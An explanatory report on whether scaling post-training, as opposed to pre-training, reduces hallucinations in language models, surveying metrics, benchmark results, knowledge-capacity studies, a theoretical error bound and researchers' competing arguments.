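# Can Scaling Post-Training Reduce Hallucinations in Language Models?

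## What hallucination is, how models are trained and how errors are counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, generate text piece by piece. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. Models have improved a great deal in other ways, but OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) still described the problem as "stubbornly hard to fully solve".

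Developers build a model in two broad phases. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and acquires most of its knowledge. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Researchers disagree about how to reduce hallucination. Some think a model must learn more facts during pre-training. Others think post-training can teach it to make better use of the facts it has and to acknowledge when it has none. Some also suspect that post-training, as developers usually do it, makes hallucination worse.

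The answer affects how large a reliable model has to be. Pre-training usually takes most of the computing power, and a larger model costs more to run with each use. If reducing hallucinations requires storing more facts, reliability will keep depending on ever larger models, and a small model on a phone will keep making things up. If post-training is enough, a small model could be reliable in a narrower sense, by answering the questions it has the facts for and declining the rest. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

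### Errors from memory and errors of reading

An OpenAI article defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". They cause problems because people may act on a false statement if it is plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind the article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A reader who asked only once could have mistaken any of these dates for fact.

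In that case the model could draw only on what training had stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Other errors occur even when the prompt contains everything needed to answer. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three instead of one. Taxonomies of hallucination call this kind of error intrinsic because it contradicts the user's prompt, while an extrinsic error contradicts the training data or the outside world. Misstating a clause of a contract that the user has pasted into the prompt is also an intrinsic error, and training the model on more facts would do little to prevent it.

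The two kinds of error can move in opposite directions. The AI company Anthropic measures them separately in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less often than previous Claude models did. But when it answered factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. A single figure for "hallucination" would have obscured this difference. The dispute over pre-training and post-training is mostly about errors the model makes when it answers from memory, without a document or search engine.

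### From raw text to assistant

Pre-training is the first stage and by far the largest. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to write or grade answers, because the text already contains the next token. But as OpenAI points out, nobody labels the sentences true or false either, so the model learns from examples of fluent language with no invalid statements marked as such.

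The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) is unusually helpful for showing the quantities involved, because the team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published data and recipes for every stage. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Pre-training produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, says "knows a great deal and can do almost nothing with it on command".

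Mid-training still trains the model to predict text, but on different data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material: long documents, reasoning, code, examples of instruction following, and records of AI agents at work. They also increased the amount of text the model could take in at once, in steps from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Because the model is still learning to predict the next token, mid-training can add facts in the same way as pre-training. Researchers who group mid-training with post-training in a comparison will therefore attribute to post-training knowledge that came from training on more text.

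In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with example answers written by people or other models. It still learns by making the given text more probable, but that text is now the answer an assistant should give. *Controllable AI* (2026) states a common view that SFT does less to teach new capability than to "elicit and format it". Whether that holds for facts is disputed. The K2 Team's largest model was trained on about 330 billion tokens in SFT, roughly a fiftieth of the amount used in pre-training and mid-training, so even a large SFT stage is small compared with the earlier training.

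Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of on example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare several of the model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods rely on what judges prefer, and a judge who can't tell whether a date is right may still prefer the answer that contains it.

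Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge's preferences with an automatic check. The model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores each one, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. The aim is to maximise E[R(x)], the average reward R over answers x that the model generates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives mathematics and code generation as typical uses, since a program can compare a result or run a test. Checkers can also be less strict. For the deep research tool, which searches the web and writes reports, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a reasoning model that graded attempts against known answers on some tasks and against a rubric on others.

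RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, and *What Broke & Why* points out that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If a model is asked for a birthday it has forgotten and never produces the right date, the checker cannot reward that answer. But the model may well produce "I don't know", which a checker can reward.

Real pipelines don't always follow this order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open family of models, follows it closely, with SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, but also describes a version that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning. For their largest model, the K2 Team put reinforcement learning before SFT. They used it to train five specialists, including one for following instructions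 and abstaining, then merged them into one model and applied SFT to fix the remaining gaps. So "the model after SFT" can mean quite different things in different reports.

### What it means to scale post-training

"Scaling post-training" has at least three meanings. It can mean using more examples, either prompts with example answers or pairs of answers for judges to compare. It can mean using more compute for reinforcement learning, so that the model makes more attempts, trains on more questions, or thinks for longer before each answer. OpenAI's reasoning models are an example of this second kind. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes them as "trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", where a chain of thought is the text a model generates to reason before it answers. Scaling post-training can also mean using better reward signals or checkers, such as a grader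 that spots more errors or a scoring rule that treats errors differently.

Only adding examples or compute is scaling in the strict sense, because the developer increases a quantity without changing the training method. A better checker changes the method. Suppose a checker gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, and the developer changes it so that a wrong answer loses a point. The model now has a reason to abstain, though the developer has added no examples or compute. A developer who multiplies the compute but keeps the old checker gives the model more practice under a rule that never penalizes a guess. A claim that "more post-training" helps or harms is hard to assess without knowing which of these changes it refers to.

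Laboratories rarely change one thing at a time, so their products are poor evidence on whether scaling post-training reduces hallucinations. In announcing *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 flagship, OpenAI credited the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". If the model hallucinates less than the one before it, any of those could be the reason.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

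Most of the measurements come from short factual questions, where a grader can compare the answer with a key. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have a single, unchanging answer. The set includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions on publicly available facts about people, in 18 categories. Its answer key goes out of date, and OpenAI's *Deep research system card* mentions accurate answers that were counted as hallucinations, for example where a well-known person had more children than the key listed.

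On SimpleQA, a false claim counts as an error even if the model hedges it. For example, a model might be asked which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. If it names the right player but adds that it thinks a teammate scored too, though it isn't sure, its answer is graded "incorrect". This is stricter than the everyday idea of a hallucination, which implies some confidence.

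Write c for the number of correct answers, i for incorrect answers and a for abstentions. The main measures are then:

- Accuracy = c / (c + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (i + a)
- Net score = (c − i) / (c + i + a)

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of specialist knowledge, uses these formulas but adds a category for partly correct answers and multiplies the net score by 100. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

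The net score is a special case of a rule that Wei and colleagues propose, in which a right answer scores one point, an abstention scores zero, and a wrong answer loses p points. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is q − p(1 − q), so answering raises the expected score only when q is above p / (1 + p). This threshold is 50% when p = 1, as in the net score, and 90% when p = 9. Plain accuracy sets p at zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday. Under the net score, a model that abstains from every question scores zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

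An invented example with 1,000 questions shows how the measures can diverge. The original model gets 400 right and 540 wrong, and abstains on 60. Variant A learns 200 more facts. If these are spread evenly over the 600 questions the original did not answer correctly, they replace 180 errors and 20 abstentions. Variant B learns no new facts, but abstains on 400 of the questions the original got wrong.

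| | Original model | Variant A: knows more | Variant B: guesses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Wrong | 540 | 360 | 140 |
| Abstentions | 60 | 40 | 460 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 90% | 90% | 23% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Net score (× 100) | −14 | +24 | +26 |

Variant A makes a third fewer errors than the original, but its hallucination rate is unchanged because it still guesses on nine out of ten questions that it can't answer. (If all 200 new facts had replaced errors, the rate would have fallen only to 85%.) Variant B's hallucination rate is much lower, with no change in accuracy. The two variants have almost the same net score but behave very differently in use. Variant A gives 200 more right answers, but more than a third of the answers it gives are wrong. Variant B declines to answer nearly half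 of all questions, and about a quarter of the answers it does give are wrong. A model can make fewer errors by knowing more or by guessing less, and a single measure can miss one of these improvements entirely. Saying that a model "learns" a fact is also a simplification, since it may already store the fact and merely fail to recall it.

Variant B is unrealistic in that it abstains only where it would have been wrong. A real model has to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and how well it can do this depends on its calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. Wei and colleagues tested calibration by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage, and also by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came up. Accuracy rose with both stated confidence and answer frequency. The models consistently overstated their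 confidence, but for the best-calibrated of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, answer frequency matched accuracy much better than stated confidence did. Although these were 2024 models, their stated confidence and answer frequencies already contained some of the information a model needs to abstain well.

OpenAI reports results for two real models that resemble the original model and Variant B. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Accuracy fell by two points, errors fell by about two thirds, and the net score rose from −51 to −4. The two models may differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show what caused the change.

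"Hallucination rate" has two definitions, which give different figures for the same two models. OpenAI divides the number of false answers by all questions, which gives 26% for the newer model and 75% for o4-mini. Jackson and colleagues divide it by the questions not answered correctly, which gives 33% (26 out of 78) and 99%. The relative gap widens as accuracy rises. A model that gets 90% right and 9% wrong, and abstains on 1%, has a hallucination rate of 9% by the first definition and 90% by the second. Both are valid, since the first measures how often a user should expect a false answer, and the second shows developers how often the model gives a false answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't know.

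Published figures do not always come with enough detail to determine this. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The scores in OpenAI's announcement were also the highest at any effort setting. All of these tests use short questions, and Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on them also writes long answers without false claims.

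### What web search hides

Besides knowing more and guessing less, a model can reduce its errors by looking answers up. Without browsing, OpenAI's o3 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%; on PersonQA, the figures were 59% and 33%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that with browsing, o3 reached 95.4% and 4.6% on SimpleQA, and 96.6% and 2.4% on PersonQA. Browsing can produce gains this large without adding facts to the model's parameters or making it more willing to abstain. A reader who saw only the scores with browsing could not tell whether the model remembered many facts or remembered few and had a good search engine.

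Training still matters when a model can search, because the model has to learn to use search well. OpenAI trained the deep research model by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, which taught it to search, click and weigh what it found. This post-training reduces hallucination by improving how the model uses sources, so it is weak evidence of how the model would behave when answering from memory.

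High scores with search are also harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that a browsing model can find a test's published answers, which would inflate its score. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so when a model's error rate is down to 4.6%, a good part of the remaining errors may be due to the test rather than the model. ChatGPT agent scored below o3 on SimpleQA, but when OpenAI staff reviewed its answers by hand, they found cases where its more thorough research had turned up possible flaws in the grading, including places where Wikipedia may be wrong.

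## The case for scaling pre-training

The case for scaling pre-training rests on arbitrary facts, which a model has to see in order to learn. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from systematic facts, which follow from rules. In the paper's examples, a model that has learned how decimals work can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, even if nobody ever wrote that comparison down, but it cannot work out from rules that *The Shining* came out in 1977. A model has to store an arbitrary fact before it can recall it, and storing more of them takes more parameters and more text.

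Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that storing a fact takes a minimum amount of information, which a better training recipe cannot reduce. For example, a founding year between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible values, so recording it takes about nine bits. Reasoning can be compressed further because one learned procedure covers many cases, and developers keep finding ways to fit the same reasoning ability into smaller models. If Li is right, a small model may catch up with today's large ones at mathematics but not at remembering dates.

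### How much a model can store

To measure a model's capacity, researchers need to know how much information its training text contains, and nobody knows that for the web. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using synthetic biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a university, an employer and a few other attributes, about 47.6 bits of information per person, not counting the name. They trained GPT-2-type models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 to 10 million of these biographies. They then used the probability each model gave to the true attributes to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored.

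When each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The network's depth and width had little effect on capacity, and newer architectures stored about as much. Compressing each parameter from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model could store the attributes of about 42 million of these invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

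The constant depends on how one measures it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, using random data that left nothing to generalise from. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. But the case for larger models depends only on capacity growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which it did in all of these experiments.

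These estimates also complicate the case for scaling pre-training. At 2 bits per parameter, the K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter model would have room for 750 billion bits, more than fifty times the estimate for Wikipedia and the textbooks. If models of that size still get facts wrong, lack of capacity is unlikely to be the whole reason.

Allen-Zhu and Li's other experiments suggest that the training text strongly affects how much knowledge a model stores. When each fact occurred 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity halved to about 1 bit per parameter. Adding seven junk tokens for every useful one cut the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20 when each useful fact occurred 100 times, by a factor of 3 at 300 occurrences, and by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a source label such as "wikipedia.org" in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. So selecting, repeating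 and labelling text may help a model store more facts than adding parameters would.

### How often a fact has to appear

The classic evidence from real web text comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* counted the pre-training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

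Kandpal and colleagues found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, at least when they could read the relevant text, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents to remove, but barely changed on those with few, because the original model had done badly on them too. Their document counts are rough (about 60% of the 300 documents they checked by hand contained relevant information), but the retraining is strong evidence that exposure causes recall.

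Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of points. If that trend held, a model would need about 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate extrapolates nearly seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest model they tested, so it is better evidence of how slow the gains were in 2022 than of what a model needs today, though Li still finds a logarithmic trend among open models released up to 2026. Kandpal and colleagues also expected little from collecting more web text. Mostly the same facts were common or rare in each corpus they compared, so another corpus would mostly repeat what the model had already seen.

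More text can even raise the rate of error if the model does not grow with it. For *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), researchers trained models on entries from a database of facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. With the amount of data fixed, larger and longer-trained models hallucinated less, but adding data made models hallucinate more because there were more facts to learn. The largest and longest-trained model, using only 1% of the database, still hallucinated about 5% of the time on facts from its training data. Always taking the most probable next token, instead of sampling, cut this to about 1.5%. On facts outside the training data, every model hallucinated at least 50% of the time.

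### Why base models make errors even on perfect data

All this concerns facts that a model could have learned with more capacity or more repetition. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI prove more generally that pre-training leads a model to generate errors even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof shows that a model that generates only valid statements must also be good at telling them from invalid ones, so a model that cannot tell them apart will generate errors.

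Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives no probability to E. The base model's distribution is g, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that g gives to E.

Now give the model a classification test, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, so they are true, and the other half are falsehoods picked evenly from E. The test counts the model as accepting a statement if g gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Let A be the set of accepted statements. The classifier can go wrong by rejecting a truth or accepting a falsehood, and each kind of statement makes up half of the test, so twice its error rate is

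2 × err_iiv = p(not A) + |E ∩ A| / |E|

Both parts of this sum have a counterpart in what the model generates:

- *Accepted falsehoods.* The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together it generates them with probability at least |E ∩ A| / |E|.
- *Rejected truths.* The training text gives rejected statements a total probability of p(not A). Let δ be the gap between this and the total probability that the model gives them. The model then generates rejected statements with probability at least p(not A) − δ. Some of those are valid, but each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones add up to at most |V|/|E|. The rest are errors.

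Adding the two gives the bound:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The bound is informative only if |V|/|E| and δ are both small. |V|/|E| is small when there are many wrong answers for each right one. For prompts, Kalai and colleagues replace this ratio with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. For birthdays this is 2/364, since both the right date and "I don't know" are valid. The gap δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pre-training tends to make it small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling that probability up or down would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should already have made that adjustment. The proof also assumes error-free training text, but Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real text to raise the model's error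 rate further.

Suppose a model has no information about anyone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The classifier is therefore wrong on half of the test, and δ is zero because it accepts nothing. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

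### Facts that appear only once

Real models have seen some birthdays and not others. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once, leaving out examples that answer "I don't know". The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the birds in a survey belong to species seen only once, the next bird may well belong to a new species. Turing estimated that probability as the share of sightings that belong to species seen once.

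If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur exactly once, then about 20% of further birthday questions, drawn in the same way, should concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. The model has no way to infer those dates, so a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The share of facts that occur once indicates how many others are missing. The errors need not fall on the people mentioned once, whose birthdays the model may well have memorised.

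For arbitrary facts with one right answer each, the theorem holds with at least 99% probability. Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term with N makes the guarantee weak for small datasets. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models have error rates barely above the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

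Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested its prediction in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film facts such as actor, director and year. As the singleton rate, the share of facts that occurred once, rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate, which the bound allows because miscalibration rose too.

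The theorem partly supports the pre-training view. It ties errors to gaps in the data, and a developer can close some of those gaps by adding text that repeats rare facts. But text about new people also adds new singletons. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a stronger result in Kalai and Vempala's setting: if a model generates any statements outside its training data, it will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data alone cannot prevent this. They assume that the training data don't indicate which unseen statements are true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for much of science. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop this assumption, and in experiments on materials science and gene regulation they found that models trained on more once-seen facts made more correct discoveries. Removing rare facts from the training data might therefore reduce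 a model's true new ideas as well as its false ones.

### GPT-4.5 as a test

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as an example of scaling "unsupervised learning", which here means pre-training, and says the resulting broader knowledge reduced hallucinations. GPT-4.5 did not reason before answering, so it is a fairly direct test of how a bigger pre-training run affects memory. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, an earlier model that also answered without reasoning first, and with o1, a reasoning model. The PersonQA results come from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025).

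| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 99% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| PersonQA | GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 20% | 72% |
| PersonQA | GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 86% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 44% |

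OpenAI published only the figures for right and wrong answers. The last two columns are calculated from those by subtraction and division, which assumes that both figures are shares of all questions.

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 made 40% fewer errors than GPT-4o, but it still answered 99.6% of the questions, rightly or wrongly. All of the improvement came from getting more questions right. When GPT-4.5 did not know the answer, it guessed about as readily as GPT-4o. This closely resembles Variant A in the earlier invented example.

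The PersonQA results fit the pre-training view less well. GPT-4.5 made far fewer errors than GPT-4o, but it gave a wrong answer to a larger share of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. o1's error rate was almost the same as GPT-4.5's, even though its accuracy was 23 points lower, because it left a quarter of the questions unanswered.

GPT-4.5 didn't isolate the effect of pre-training either. OpenAI called it a step forward in scaling "pre-training and post-training", and trained it with new supervision techniques as well as the supervised fine-tuning and RLHF it had used for GPT-4o. Greater caution can't explain the SimpleQA gain, since the model was almost no more cautious. But we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gain came from newly stored facts and how much from better recall of facts that a smaller model might also have stored. The larger run was also expensive.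 OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "very large and compute-intensive" and was already unsure at launch whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term.

### Models that decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues, who proved the theorem, also give the most important reply to it. They write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". They describe a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to answer what it can, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, and neither does a model that says "I don't know" to everything.

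The theorem allows for this through δ. Suppose the training text answers every birthday question, while the model gives all its probability to "I don't know". The training text gives that response no probability, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The model is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because its answers don't resemble the training text, but it isn't necessarily overconfident. A model can accurately estimate how likely its best guess is to be right and still withhold the guess. It then counts as miscalibrated only because people on the web seldom write down what they don't know.

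Pre-training rewards a model for resembling its training text, so it gives the model little reason to abstain more often than that text does. Post-training can reward other behavior. In a talk on the paper, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination, although current tests give models a reason to guess. Miao and Kearns found that even a crude intervention can weaken the link between rare facts and errors. They deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy or teaching the models new facts.

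However, abstaining reduces errors without adding correct answers. GPT-4o could have matched GPT-4.5's error rate on SimpleQA by declining two-fifths of the questions it got wrong, but it would still have answered only 38% of all questions correctly, compared with GPT-4.5's 62.5%.

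## The case for scaling post-training

The case for post-training became public in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the journalist Craig Smith on the *Eye on AI* podcast that he was "quite hopeful" that improving the RLHF step could simply teach the model not to hallucinate. On whether the model would really learn this, he said, "Let's find out." In Coconote's transcript of the interview, *Ilya Sutskever's Insights on AI Evolution*, he also gives the approach "quite a high chance" of solving the problem completely.

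Sutskever thought that pre-training teaches a model about the world and RLHF improves its output. Smith had asked a GPT model about himself, and it had listed awards he never won. He doubted that an army of human trainers was an efficient way to teach a model about reality. Sutskever disagreed because, in his view, the pre-trained models "already have the knowledge", and the trainers only have to teach them that hallucination is never acceptable. This overstates what the models know, since no model's training data includes every journalist's prizes. But trainers can still teach a model to stop inventing prizes for Smith, even if it has no record of the ones he won.

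### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought hallucinations had a more fundamental cause. When Smith wrote about the disagreement in IEEE Spectrum, LeCun (2023) recommended the article and restated his view that AI systems ultimately have to be grounded in reality and can't learn from language alone. Sutskever had argued on the podcast that text already contains a good deal of information about reality. For example, even models trained only on text represent purple as closer to blue than to red.

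In May 2023 LeCun raised a more practical objection, according to Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?* He said that human knowledge is enormous and that nobody will cover it by "paying a few thousand people in Kenya or India to rate answers". He thought it would take millions of volunteers, vetted the way Wikipedia vets its editors. This is a serious problem if raters have to correct a model one fact at a time, but much less so if they can teach it a general habit, such as declining when unsure, that carries over to questions no rater has seen.

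LeCun also had a mathematical objection. On slides for a March 2024 talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer is correct less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still held this view in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

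The formula wrongly assumes that every token is equally risky, that the risks are independent, and that a model never recovers from a mistake. In a sentence about somebody's birthday, nearly all the risk is in the date. Writing more can also make an answer more reliable. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" when it replied with only a number, but Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably gets such counts right by first spelling the word letter by letter.

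Training can also change e, the error rate per token. If e were 0.001%, a 500-token answer would be correct 99.5% of the time. A model that replies "I don't know" has almost no chance of stating a falsehood, whatever its error rate on the answer it withheld. The formula does show, however, that long factual answers need a very low error rate per token, which is a harder target than anything SimpleQA measures.

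### Why imitation teaches guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a more detailed argument for reinforcement learning in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Suppose a fine-tuning example gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*. If that fact is in the graph, the model learns to output facts it has stored. If another example gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and that fact isn't in the graph, the model learns to make up answers, even though the example is accurate.

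The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) that the people who write example answers don't know which facts the model has already learned. When an example relies on a fact the model hasn't learned, the model may memorise that single question and answer, which is harmless but not much use. Or it may generalise, as its developers want it to, and learn to give a plausible answer whether or not it has the fact.

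Adding examples of "I don't know" doesn't solve this, because the writers don't know which questions the model can't answer. They can teach it to refuse all questions about people, say, but that is worse than teaching it to refuse only the questions it can't answer. Training on a stronger model's answers has the same flaw, since the two models know different things. The weaker model learns to make up answers to questions that only the stronger one could answer, and may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, a popular shortcut at the time, would hallucinate more for this reason.

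Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by scoring the model's own answers. Scoring requires knowing the correct answers, but not which facts the model has learned. Made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly, so over many questions the model should learn to answer when it has learned the relevant facts and abstain otherwise. Schulman still saw a use for supervised fine-tuning, which can show a model how to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit an error. Reinforcement learning can then teach it when to do so. Goldberg adds that this order may be necessary, because if a model never says "I don't know", the scorer has no such answers to reward.

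No new experiments supported these arguments, and one of the first people to reply to Goldberg's post said the existing evidence contradicted them. In OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone hallucinated less than both base models and models further trained with RLHF. Another reader replied that the advantage over RLHF held only for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

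Schulman thought the RLHF of 2023 was poorly suited to reducing hallucinations. Its reward model predicted which of two answers a person would prefer, but not how much better or more accurate one was, so it gave little guidance on how unsure a model should be before expressing doubt. Raters often lacked the information to check a statement, and tended to reward "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers were even harder to judge because they usually mix true and false claims; in extreme cases, a hundred lines of code might contain a single error. His argument therefore supports post-training with a better reward signal, but gives no reason to expect that more of the same RLHF would help.

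### Whether a model can tell what it knows

Schulman's argument depends on the empirical premise that a model has some internal signal of whether it knows an answer. Pre-training does little to encourage a model to abstain based on this signal, but post-training could. Without such a signal, rewards could teach a model to abstain more or less often, but not to abstain on the right questions.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic looked for this signal in two ways. First they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, called P(True). Then they trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. P(True) also worked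 well on a range of open-ended tasks, and worked better when the model could compare several of its own attempts before judging one.

The P(IK) results were more mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found that models' estimates of whether they knew an answer partly generalised to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there. This bears directly on LeCun's objection about raters, because the better these estimates carry over to new subjects, the fewer questions raters need to cover. The models predate ChatGPT, so the result is better evidence that a signal exists than of how good it is now.

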